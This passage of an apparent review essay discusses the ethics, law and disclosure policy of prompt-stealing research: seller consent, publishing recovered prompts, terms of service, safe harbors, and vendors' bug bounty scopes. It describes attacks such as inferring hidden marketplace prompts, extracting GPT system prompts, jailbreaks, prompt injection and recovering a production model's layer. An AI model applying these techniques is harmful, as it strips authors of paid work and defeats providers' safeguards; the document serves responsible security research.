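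The worry is more serious when a study has only one target. A case study of a famous application loses much of its value if the researchers cannot say what they found, and removing the name may not hide which application it was. The researchers may then have to choose between giving a vague account and publishing details without the developer's consent. The public interest can outweigh the developer's refusal if the finding affects the application's users, as a hidden instruction to recommend a sponsor's products would, but not if the finding is only that the prompt is clever.

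### Are willing authors typical?

Prompt authors who agree to appear in a paper may differ from those who refuse. They may have less to lose, or sell simpler prompts. How much this matters depends on which permission the researchers asked for.

If researchers ask sellers only for permission to publish their prompts, the bias from refusals affects only the examples. The researchers can run the attack on a random sample, calculate the rates from all of it and then show examples from sellers who agreed. If they test only the prompts of sellers who agreed in advance, the bias affects the results. Suppose half of all sellers agree to a test, and the attack works on 60% of their prompts but on only 30% of the prompts of sellers who refuse. The study would report 60%, although the true rate for the marketplace is 45%.

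This may have happened with Prometheus. If consent worked as Zhao and colleagues describe, all of their marketplace examples came from willing sellers, so the attack's success rate may not hold for other sellers. They do not say whether any seller refused. The other papers also do not report how many authors the researchers asked, or how many agreed, refused or did not answer, so a reader cannot judge the problem. Yang and colleagues say that they obtained authorisation for what they printed, but a reader cannot tell whether they dropped other examples for lack of it.

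### Rewriting and anonymising an example

Rewriting a prompt before publishing it as an example may protect its author, but it prevents readers from checking the example. If a paper shows a rewritten original beside a stolen version, the rewriting partly determines how similar the two are. Yang and colleagues do not explain whether the stolen text in such a pair came from the real prompt or the altered one.

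Researchers can rewrite the prompt, use it to generate a new output, run the attack on that output and print the result. Readers then see a real attack that they can repeat, on a prompt that nobody sells. The example no longer proves that the attack worked on the commercial original, but one example would be weak evidence of that anyway. The success rate is better evidence, and the researchers can let reviewers inspect the originals in confidence.

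The author can also confirm a result, as the developers of Math and Global Travel Planner did. This is fairly good evidence, because a developer has little to gain by falsely admitting that somebody copied their product.

Rewriting also protects the prompt's author less than one might expect, because buyers pay for what a prompt does and care little about its phrasing. PRSA measures success by comparing outputs rather than wording, so by its test a faithful paraphrase of a commercial prompt is a stolen prompt. For example, a prompt might ask for a chatty product advertisement with a catchy title, emoji and tags. Changing "chatty" to "informal" and putting the tags first alters the wording and structure, but a reader who pastes in the new version will get much the same advertisement.

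To protect a prompt's function, researchers have to change what it does. They could turn the product advertisement into an invitation to an event, or drop the one feature that makes it unusual. Each change makes the example less like the prompt they attacked, and there is no general rule for how far to go. The prompt's author is in the best position to know which feature sells it, so it made sense for Yang and colleagues to send authors the rewritten versions, even though these no longer contained the authors' own words.

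If a paper prints a rewritten image prompt beside the seller's showcase picture, anyone can search for the picture and find the listing. The researchers should instead generate a new picture from the rewritten prompt, and leave out the listing's title and the seller's username. Anonymity can protect a small seller, but it is hardly possible for a well-known GPT. An educational application with a million conversations and a particular hidden feature is identifiable from that description alone, so the researchers need the developer's agreement to publish the example.

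### Authors who do not reply

Many sellers use pseudonyms, and some abandon their accounts. A reasonable attempt to reach the seller is usually enough for giving notice or making a report, because neither requires a reply. Permission to publish an example does require a reply, so researchers whose request goes unanswered do not have permission.

The reasons for setting a disclosure deadline when a vendor ignores a software bug do not justify treating silence as consent to publish an example. Users remain exposed while the vendor does nothing, and publication may help them. Leaving a particular prompt out of an appendix puts nobody in danger, and the researchers can still report the result and illustrate it with something else.

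An abandoned account suggests that the author no longer cares, but researchers cannot tell it apart from the account of someone on holiday. They need not ask a seller's permission to quote a stock phrase that thousands of people use, such as "highly detailed".

### When the marketplace agrees and the author refuses

The prompt's author should decide whether it is published. PromptBase does not claim to own the prompts on its site, and the author loses more than the marketplace if a prompt is exposed. A marketplace can give consent for matters concerning its own business, such as tests on its systems or screenshots of its pages. Its interests may also conflict with the author's. For example, a marketplace about to launch a new protection for showcases might welcome a vivid example of theft, even if publishing it would harm the author.

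If a prompt's author agrees to publication but the marketplace refuses, the researchers can normally print the prompt and leave out the screenshots, unless the author has promised the marketplace exclusive rights. They do not need permission to name the marketplace, because buyers and sellers have a legitimate interest in knowing which sites an attack affects.

The same division exists between OpenAI and GPT developers. Yang and colleagues report a positive response from OpenAI, but they did not treat it as permission to copy anyone's application and asked the developers of both GPTs separately.

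### The hidden feature in Math

The Easter egg that PRSA found in Math is an ASCII-art story that starts when a user enters a certain digit in calculator mode. Yang and colleagues publish both the feature and the digit. They say the developers confirmed the recovered prompt and permitted the replica, but they do not report separate permission to publish the Easter egg.

The developers may well have considered publishing the secret part of the same agreement. They knew what the researchers had recovered, allowed a replica, and later let Yang and colleagues publish one of their emails. But the paper reveals the secret to every reader, including those who would never have stumbled on it in the replica. The researchers could have written only that they found an undocumented feature and that the developers confirmed it.

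Printing the detail lets readers open the real application, type the digit and confirm that the attack found something true, without seeing the system prompt. Few examples in this field are so easy to check. That benefit and the trivial harm make publication defensible here. Still, since the researchers were already writing to the developers, it would have been better to ask permission and report the answer in the paper. If the secret had been a discount code or the answers to a school test, the developers' confirmation would not have been enough to justify publishing it.

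Permission to publish an example may not cover later versions of it. After the developers changed Math's link, Yang and colleagues ran the attack again, concluded that the trigger had probably moved to another digit, published the new digit on their site and updated the replica. They report confirming the update with the developers by email. Nothing suggests that the developers had moved the trigger to hide it again. If they had, publishing the new digit would have defeated their purpose, and their earlier agreement to a replica would not have justified it. Unlike a paper, which records one moment, a hosted copy that is updated to match the original is a continuing use of someone's work, so its hosts should ask again when the original changes significantly.

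### Harmful prompts

If a researcher buys a prompt that makes a model write convincing phishing emails, asking the prompt's author for consent does little to settle whether to publish it. The author may welcome the publicity, and a refusal would not protect any legitimate interest. The people who would receive the emails have the most at stake, but the researcher has no way to ask for their consent.

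Beneficence is a better guide than consent when deciding whether to publish a prompt. The researcher should describe what the prompt does but leave out the working text, even if the prompt's author offers it freely. If the author refuses, the researcher may still report that such prompts are on sale. It may also be wise to tell the marketplace before the seller, who could otherwise move the listing elsewhere.

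A milder and much more common version of the problem is that many image prompts name living artists, and some name celebrities. The prompt's author can agree to publication for themselves, but not for the people it names. If a printed example would link an artist to imitations they never approved, the researchers can usually make the same point by substituting a painter who died centuries ago.

### Consent from volunteers in user studies

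Two of the papers also describe consent from volunteers who judged how similar the outputs were. These volunteers are research subjects, and their consent covers their own time, answers and personal data. It does not give permission to publish a seller's prompt, although a reader skimming an ethics section for the word "consent" could easily mistake it for that permission.

Yang and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, half with doctorates in information security and half general users. They explained the study's purpose and how they would use the data, obtained explicit consent and anonymised the answers. Their university has no formal institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects in many countries. Its research ethics committee reviewed the evaluation internally instead, and an expert on intellectual property law and research ethics advised on it.

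Zhao and colleagues had 103 volunteers rate pairs of images, and told them only that the study concerned judgments of similarity. They kept the purpose vague to avoid influencing the ratings and publicising prompt stealing. Volunteers gave informed consent, could stop at any time and could withdraw their answers afterwards. The researchers considered the study exempt from formal review because the risk was minimal. Their own breakdown of ages raises some doubt about that exemption, because it shows that about one volunteer was under 18, and they do not mention a parent's permission.

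Telling volunteers only part of the purpose is acceptable in a study like this, because comparing two harmless pictures carries the same risk whatever the comparison is for. The same vagueness would undermine a seller's consent. To decide, a seller needs to know that the study will try to recover the prompt behind a showcase and may print the result, and a request to use the showcase "for a study of AI images" does not disclose this.

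## Permission to test a commercial service

Even if every seller agrees, a researcher still has to run the attack on another company's website or model. That company has its own claims, which depend on how people use its accounts and computers rather than on who wrote a prompt.

Most AI services require users to open an account and accept terms of service. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that the leading companies' terms prohibit safety research and so expose anyone who does it to a ban or a lawsuit. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recounts how Midjourney banned Reid Southen, who had reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. A ban can also halt a research group's other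 studies if they depend on the same account.

Two US statutes add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and lets injured companies sue. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, even if nobody copies the work afterwards. Reading a public showcase on PromptBase is unlikely to break either law. Attacks on GPTs carry more risk, because the attacker has to log in and send messages to the application.

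### Anti-hacking law

In May 2022, the U.S. Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Finding flaws in order to extort a system's owners does not count as good faith.

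Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge, even for people who are not researchers. Prosecutors are to focus on people who had no right to use a computer at all, or who knowingly entered a part that was closed to them, such as another user's email. A researcher who logs in to a chatbot with a valid account and asks questions its terms forbid therefore faces little risk of federal prosecution.

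The company can still sue, because the Justice Department's policy doesn't affect civil liability, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. It is also unclear how much AI research meets the policy's definition of good-faith security research. An attack that recovers a hidden system prompt looks like a test for a security flaw, but a study of whether a chatbot flatters its users probably doesn't. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, as saying that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

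### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss requested one to let researchers bypass safeguards on generative-AI models to study bias. HackerOne and others wanted it to cover harmful outputs more generally. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Register recommended refusing the exemption and that the Librarian accepted all of her recommendations.

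The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She refused because section 1201 did not seem to be what stood in its way. The supporters had named three barriers, and she doubted that getting past any of them in the ways they described was circumvention:

- Accounts: a banned researcher who opens a new account logs in with valid credentials, which most district courts do not treat as bypassing a lock.
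- Rate limits: a researcher who spaces out requests is staying within the limit.
- Safeguards: a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, goes through the same process as any other prompt.

She said that companies' terms and bans were blocking the research, and that a copyright exemption could not change them. She added that granting an exemption might wrongly imply that any research it didn't cover was illegal.

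The refusal still helped researchers, because it put on record the Office's doubt that jailbreaking violates section 1201 at all. But the Register stressed that the evidence was thin, and a court could disagree with her. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises her in these proceedings, already disagrees with her on one point. It considers a jailbreak that extracts a system prompt to be circumvention, because the model's training is meant to keep the prompt hidden. On that view, prompt leaking could violate section 1201, though prompt stealing from ordinary outputs probably would not.

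According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The Office has not yet decided on any new exemption. The first comments on new proposals are due December 7, 2026, and replies are due March 22, 2027.

### What a safe harbor promises

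A safe harbor is a promise by the company that owns or controls a system not to take legal or account action against research that follows stated rules. It binds only that company, and researchers usually do not need to apply for it. The company typically agrees not to sue researchers or report them to the authorities, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the test. In return, researchers must test only the listed systems, avoid harm and, in many cases, report what they find.

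Many safe harbors protect researchers from legal action but not from account suspension, so a researcher can still lose access halfway through an experiment. In *Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for both a legal safe harbor, which protects against lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects against suspensions.

A safe harbor also protects researchers less if the company alone decides who qualifies. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, according to the Knight Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A company with that power can read a researcher's findings before deciding whether the safe harbor applies. HackerOne recommends that the two sides settle such disputes by reference to accepted practice, and that a company never withdraw protection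 retroactively.

### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt for their own AI systems. It builds on a 2022 version for conventional software. The table compares the clauses of HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* with those of its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

| Clause | Software (2022) | AI (2026) |
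|---|---|---|
| Protected activity | Accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw | Accessing or using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct a potential flaw or unintended outcome |
| Use of the findings | Mainly for the safety of that class of product or its users | Mainly for the safety of that AI system or its users |
| Terms of service | Company waives conflicting restrictions | Company exempts the research from restrictions that interfere, "on a limited basis" |
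| Legal action | No lawsuit or report, even for bypassing technical protections | The same |
| Lawsuits by others | Company makes known that the research was in good faith | The same, if the researcher asks and the company has the information |
| Conditions | Effort to follow the programme's guidelines; programme active | Company owns or controls the system; researcher reports to it while the programme is active |

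The AI version's main extension, in the first row, lets a researcher study an "unintended outcome" without showing that it is a security hole, so it also covers behavioural flaws such as sycophancy. Dropping the word "solely" also helps academics, who nearly always want a publication as well.

Other changes make the AI version narrower. A paper that warns prompt authors on every marketplace mainly benefits people outside the system tested, so the 2022 wording fits it better. Researchers who find nothing may also fail to meet the reporting condition because they think they have nothing to report. They would be wise to send a short report anyway.

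Neither version mentions account suspensions. The exemption from the terms of service makes a ban harder to justify, but the company does not promise to keep the account open. If someone else sues the researcher, the company offers only to confirm the facts, not to pay for a lawyer.

The AI version gives examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith: withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying an AI system to build a competing product. The last example could be a problem for prompt-stealing research. Yang and colleagues did not intend their replicas of two GPTs to compete with the originals, but a free working copy of a commercial application is close to a competing product. The statement advises researchers to ask before doing anything doubtful, which would include hosting a replica.

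Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's report names an AI vendor that has adopted the framework. The announcement mentions Anthropic, but only as a HackerOne customer. By contrast, Kayak, GitLab and Yahoo were trying out the 2022 version when it launched, according to Computer Weekly. New HackerOne programmes get the software version by default but have to opt in to the AI one. Those that opt in display a badge, so a researcher can check a company's page for it.

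Some AI vendors have written their own terms for researchers. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues. IBM (2025) protects only research on security flaws and requires researchers to avoid harming IBM or the public. IBM could interpret this to include harm to its reputation, which almost any published flaw might cause.

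### AI as the tool or the target

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published in August 2026 by disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, covers ten bills in seven states. None of the bills has a safe harbor for authorised security research that uses an AI model, though they also create no new offences for researchers. Their duties fall on large AI developers. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

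Some security research uses AI as a tool. For example, a tester hired to check a hospital's network might ask a chatbot to sort through scan results. The hospital has agreed to the test, but the chatbot's vendor may not know that and may treat the request as an attempted attack. In research on AI, the model is the target, and the researcher needs its vendor's permission. HackerOne's framework is written for research on AI, so it would do little for the hospital's tester.

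Disclose.io fears that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will have one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, though it labels this indirect effect an inference. The laws concern disasters, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the companies were already refusing ambiguous requests. Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes the hospital's tester, but it does not forbid the vendor from refusing.

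Prompt stealing can involve both kinds of research. If a researcher uses one company's chatbot to infer the system prompt of an application on another company's platform, permission from the platform company does not bind the chatbot company.

### Permission from PromptBase but not from sellers

Suppose PromptBase gives a researcher written permission to run a prompt-stealing tool on 200 listings, and none of the sellers knows about it. PromptBase can waive its own rule against stealing prompts, allow automated copying of the showcases and promise not to close the researcher's account. It can also authorise the use of its servers, which should remove any claim it might have had under anti-hacking law.

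A company that permits testing of its service cannot waive claims that belong to other people. In the *Rules of Engagement* for its bug bounty programme, GitHub gives up its own anti-circumvention claims against researchers but warns that it "cannot bind any third party". On the prompt marketplace PromptBase, the third parties are the sellers, who may have copyright or trade-secret claims, and the vendor of the AI model the researcher uses to test the stolen prompts.

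Section 1201 defines circumvention as bypassing a technological measure without the copyright owner's authority. If a prompt is protected by copyright, the owner is normally its author. PromptBase's permission to bypass the paywall that hides the text might therefore not be enough, unless its agreement with sellers gave it the right to grant that permission. A researcher who works only from the showcase avoids this problem, because PromptBase displays it to everyone.

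The researcher in this case can reasonably run the test. The sellers have only weak legal claims against someone who infers a prompt from a public showcase, and a test that stays on the researcher's own computer causes them no loss. The researcher can report the success rate in the paper, but still needs the seller's agreement to print a prompt or host a copy. If a seller sues, PromptBase can confirm that it approved the research but cannot stop the lawsuit.

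A marketplace could extend its permission to sellers' listings by adding a clause to its seller agreement that lets it authorise tests of those listings within stated limits. It could also adopt a rule from GitHub, which passes details of a report to an affected third party only after that party promises not to take legal action against the researcher. A seller who refused would learn less about the weakness, but the marketplace could still give that seller a general warning.

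### Asking first: the production-model study

Permission is simpler when one company owns everything at stake. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that customers could recover part of a commercial model by sending it ordinary queries. They described such a model as

$$f_\theta(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g_\theta(p)),$$

where $g_\theta$ turns a prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, the matrix $W$ expands that list into a score for every word or word fragment the model can produce, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores follow a pattern that gives away $h$, the model's width, and with enough queries $W$ itself, up to a mathematical transformation. For under $20, the team recovered the whole matrix from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

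OpenAI approved the extraction before it took place. The researchers tested five OpenAI models because these were the only commercial models they could get advance permission to test. OpenAI then confirmed the results were correct, and the researchers deleted all data associated with the attack.

The researchers published the widths of three models that OpenAI had since retired. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, but reported that OpenAI had confirmed their figures. The paper is inconsistent about how far the attack went. According to one sentence, extracting the full layer worked on all five models, but the results table marks that step as not carried out on three of them, to keep the weights secure.

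Carlini and colleagues shared the attack with every service they knew to be vulnerable, and with several others that a variant might affect. Before publication, OpenAI and Google changed their model APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues do not list the changes but compare them to the defences they propose, such as rejecting requests that combine two settings the attack relied on.

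The approval worked well here partly because OpenAI owned the weights. No seller had a stake in them, so OpenAI could agree to the test, check the result and fix the problem itself. PromptBase could not do all three for a prompt that a seller wrote.

### Can a company choose its critics?

If researchers need approval, a company can give it to people it trusts and ignore everyone else. Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' existing access programmes represent too little of the research community and are not independent of corporate interests. OpenAI, for example, selects its outside testers through an application process and commissions their work. Klyman and colleagues add that much of the research on AI companies' systems comes from labs with direct connections to those companies, while less connected researchers may not want to risk breaking the companies' terms.

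Of the production-model study's 14 authors, nine worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. A graduate student with no contacts at either company might have struggled to get the same permission. But OpenAI does not seem to have used its approval to suppress criticism. It let a team made up mostly of a rival's employees publish that its models leaked information. The only thing the paper reports withholding at OpenAI's request is the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models, so readers have to take the researchers' and OpenAI's word that those figures were right.

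A refusal would not have kept the method secret either. The team had also tested it on open models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, which they could do without anyone's approval, and another group found the same weakness independently. The paper would have lost its most useful part, the evidence that the attack worked on a product people were paying for.

A standing safe harbor is a better answer to the objection than case-by-case approval, because the company commits to it before knowing who will use it or what they will find. Companies may not offer one voluntarily, since several told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government made them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes another option, which is to write a safe harbor into the contract between a developer and an outside evaluator so that the evaluator has less reason to soften its conclusions.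 It concedes that negotiating such terms may make agreements more complex and costly to set up, which would favour large organisations over individual academics.

Asking permission first makes most sense when a test would take something confidential from the company, as the production-model study did, or could disrupt the service for other people. Asking is harder to justify when the researcher only does what any visitor can do, such as study a showcase, because a refusal would protect little except the company's reputation. A researcher who asks should agree in advance on what the company may remove from the paper. Letting the company withhold one specific number does little harm, but if it had to approve the whole text, it could decide what its critics say.

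## What counts as a reportable flaw

A company may reject a researcher's report even if the researcher had permission to test the service. Companies that invite reports usually publish a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw they will consider. Many of these companies run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, while others accept reports without paying. A report outside the scope normally earns no reward and may never reach anyone who could act on it.

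### Do AI flaws need their own category?

Security engineers usually define a vulnerability by the security goal it breaks, mainly keeping data secret, preventing unauthorised changes and keeping a service running. One side in the dispute over AI flaws holds that these goals are still enough. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, illustrate this view with a command that leaks sensitive data. The attacker might have used SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input, or prompt injection, which slips instructions into text that a model reads. Both are vulnerabilities on this view because both leak the data.

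The other side holds that faults in models need separate treatment. An engineer can usually trace a conventional bug to particular lines of code and change them. A language model follows patterns it learned from data, so it has no faulty line to correct and may fail on one attempt but not the next. OpenAI took this position on its bounty page in 2024, telling researchers that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

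The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a flaw can both expose a secret and be impossible to patch. The first view does not easily cover harms that break no security goal, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. Piao and colleagues note that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, so by their reasoning, what has changed is what people expect of AI. The comparison is limited because a chatbot can also write the letter.

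Unpredictability is the weaker of the two arguments for a separate category, because a company can specify how often an attack must work to count as reportable. The lack of a patch is a better reason to handle a flaw differently, though not a good reason to refuse reports of it.

### What 264 vendors accept

To find out what companies do in practice, Piao and colleagues compiled a list of 264 vendors from AI product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each vendor's reporting policy on its website, on bounty platforms and in security.txt files, which websites use to post security contacts. They then sorted the passages about AI by theme. Two researchers independently labelled 100 passages and mostly agreed. They also compared archived versions of the policies to see when they had changed.

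Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. The figures for particular flaws therefore come from a small number of policies:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
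| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Piao and colleagues give 17% for hallucination in their introduction, but their counts support the 14% given later in the paper. The 90% for model extraction is based on only ten mentions, nine of which accept reports. Across the whole sample, about 3% of vendors explicitly accept reports of model extraction and about 1% explicitly accept reports of jailbreaks.

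Vendors were most likely to accept a flaw when their policies described it by its effect, such as access to another customer's data. They accepted 29 of 32 such mentions (91%), which suggests that most companies lean towards the first view. When vendors explained an exclusion, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Only two said they could not patch the flaw, although that argument is prominent in the debate.

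Prompt stealing is not among the study's categories. Model extraction is similar in method, but Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept it because their own intellectual property is at risk. A stolen marketplace prompt belongs to someone other than the vendor. In 2023, four vendors added exclusions for issues such as prompt extraction and off-topic chatbot replies.

The study sorts vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors (17%) explain how to report AI flaws, even if they send some kinds to an unpaid channel. The 115 silent vendors (44%) accept security reports without mentioning AI. The other 103 (39%) are labeled restrictive, which is misleading because only seven refuse AI reports outright, while 96 have no channel for reports of any kind.

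A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its disclosure policy does not mention them. The company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool, does not mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it patched one that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Researchers should therefore report AI flaws even when the policy does not mention AI.

Piao and colleagues also found that policies lag behind both research and public incidents. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay for prompt injection looks much shorter, but the evidence is shaky because Piao and colleagues date the first policy to mention it, from the software company Asana, to 2020, about two years before the term came into use.

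Vendors' policies also cover different problems from those that appear in incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the roughly 320 incidents that the researchers linked to vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overrepresents the most visible harms. The researchers also could not see what vendors fixed privately. Their findings show that written policies lag behind incidents, which matters to a researcher deciding where to send a report, but they do not show that companies ignored the flaws.

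### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's programme has changed the most since Piao and colleagues' study, which covered policies up to August 2025. They grouped OpenAI with vendors that took AI reports only through a separate, unpaid channel. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that fall short of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts, for example, prompt injections that hijack another person's AI agent, if they work at least 50% of the time.

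Jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The company used to cite the lack of a discrete fix as a reason to exclude model safety from its bounty, and now considers whether a flaw has one when deciding which unlisted flaws to accept. In November 2026, OpenAI also raised the top payout in its separate security bounty to $172,000, including bonuses. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes changes to the bounty's rewards but not to its scope.

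OpenAI assigns CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities, to technical flaws in its products. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, so a researcher who reports one should not expect a public CVE entry to cite.

In May 2026, Anthropic closed its separate vulnerability disclosure programme, which had excluded adversarial testing of its models, and sent researchers to its bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The change did not widen the programme's scope much. The bounty covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks researchers to email to a dedicated address. Anthropic also offers a discretionary $100 for reports that lead it to describe a security risk in its documentation. By paying for these reports, even a small sum, it recognises that a warning can be a useful response to a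 flaw.

Google launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. Its predecessor accepted some prompt injections, including hidden ones that changed a victim's account, according to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the new programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, which Google wants users to report through its products instead. But the programme pays for attacks that alter a victim's account, leak sensitive information or extract a model's parameters, so a prompt injection that does one of these things may still qualify if the report focuses on the result.

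Google excludes jailbreaks for largely practical reasons. Its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which is a problem for a programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw. These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but a serious one can still do harm.

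OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for the jailbreaks that worry them most. In mid-2026, OpenAI raised the reward in its private biology programme to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a similar find. Its participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. A researcher who mainly wants to publish may be better off reporting to the unpaid email address, though its terms are worth checking too.

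### Transluce's two categories

Vendors' scopes decide what they will pay for. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has to decide which flaws to tell developers about before it publishes. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

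1. It is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable.
2. Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete, near-term harm, and it would give them meaningful help.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This category covers conventional security holes and a small number of severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and, for publicly available systems, usually publishes within 60 days.

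Most problems with how a model responds, including sycophancy, deception and hate speech, count as behavioural flaws. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these in advance. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a chatbot manipulates its users, for instance, publicity may help people choose a safer product without giving attackers anything useful.

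The third condition follows from the purpose of advance notice. A developer needs time before publication mainly to fix the flaw, so a delay achieves less when no fix is possible. But an outside researcher often doesn't know whether a fix exists, because they see only the model's replies, while the developer can see the code, the filters and the training process. In doubtful cases, the researcher may have to contact the developer just to find out which category applies.

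The word "fix" should also be read loosely. According to Piao and colleagues, Google has said that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible, yet Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. A developer can often block a particular technique even if someone later finds another. If only permanent fixes counted, few safeguard weaknesses would meet the third condition.

### How prompt stealing fits

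Suppose PromptBase's server accidentally sent the full text of every paid prompt to each visitor's browser, where anyone could read it in the page's code without paying. Both sides of the dispute would consider this a security vulnerability, and it would count as one under Transluce's policy, because the site would be exposing a secret and its engineers could fix the leak. Prompt stealing has much the same result for the prompt author, but the attacker works only from the showcase example that PromptBase displays on purpose.

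PromptBase's *Bug Bounty Hall of Fame* offers $100 to $300 for a paywall bypass, a disclosure of sensitive information or a business logic flaw (a way to misuse a site's normal features). It does not list inferring prompts from showcases as either eligible or excluded.

A researcher could argue that prompt stealing fits all three descriptions. The attacker uses information the site reveals to get something that works like a paid prompt without paying the seller. PromptBase's ban on listings that are easy to reproduce from their examples also supports this argument.

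Reconstructing a hidden prompt from its outputs is best classed as a "business logic flaw", because PromptBase requires sellers to display raw outputs and then charges for text that those outputs can reveal. PromptBase could reply that its server never released the hidden text and that its paywall worked. The point about the paywall is fair, because the attacker has not got past it. The company could also say that the fault lies in the AI model, and its bounty excludes vulnerabilities in third-party services it does not control.

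The bounty also excludes reports without "a demonstrable impact". A general warning that information leaks from showcases would probably fail this test. A stronger report would compare several purchased prompts with the versions the attack recovered, show that both produce similar outputs and give the cost of each attempt. Yang and colleagues produced evidence of this kind when they tested PRSA.

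A researcher who finds a way to extract a GPT's hidden system prompt would most obviously report it to OpenAI. OpenAI's safety bounty covers vulnerabilities that expose its own proprietary information, but the prompt usually belongs to an independent developer. Its security bounty covers users accessing data beyond their permissions, but an attacker who infers a prompt from ordinary replies has arguably stayed within those permissions. OpenAI could therefore refuse the report under either programme, even though the developer would want to know about the flaw.

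Google's older rules were clearer but no more lenient. They covered extracting a system prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information, and they excluded attacks that recovered a model's design or weights imprecisely. Requiring similar precision for prompt stealing would wrongly exclude most of it, because an attack can succeed without recovering the prompt's exact wording.

Transluce wrote its policy for evaluations of AI systems, not marketplaces, but its conditions are still a useful test. Prompt stealing partly meets the first condition, because PromptBase bans it, but people disagree about where theft ends and fair imitation of a style begins. It probably meets the second, since tools such as PRSA make copying cheap and sellers could lose money quickly, although each loss is small.

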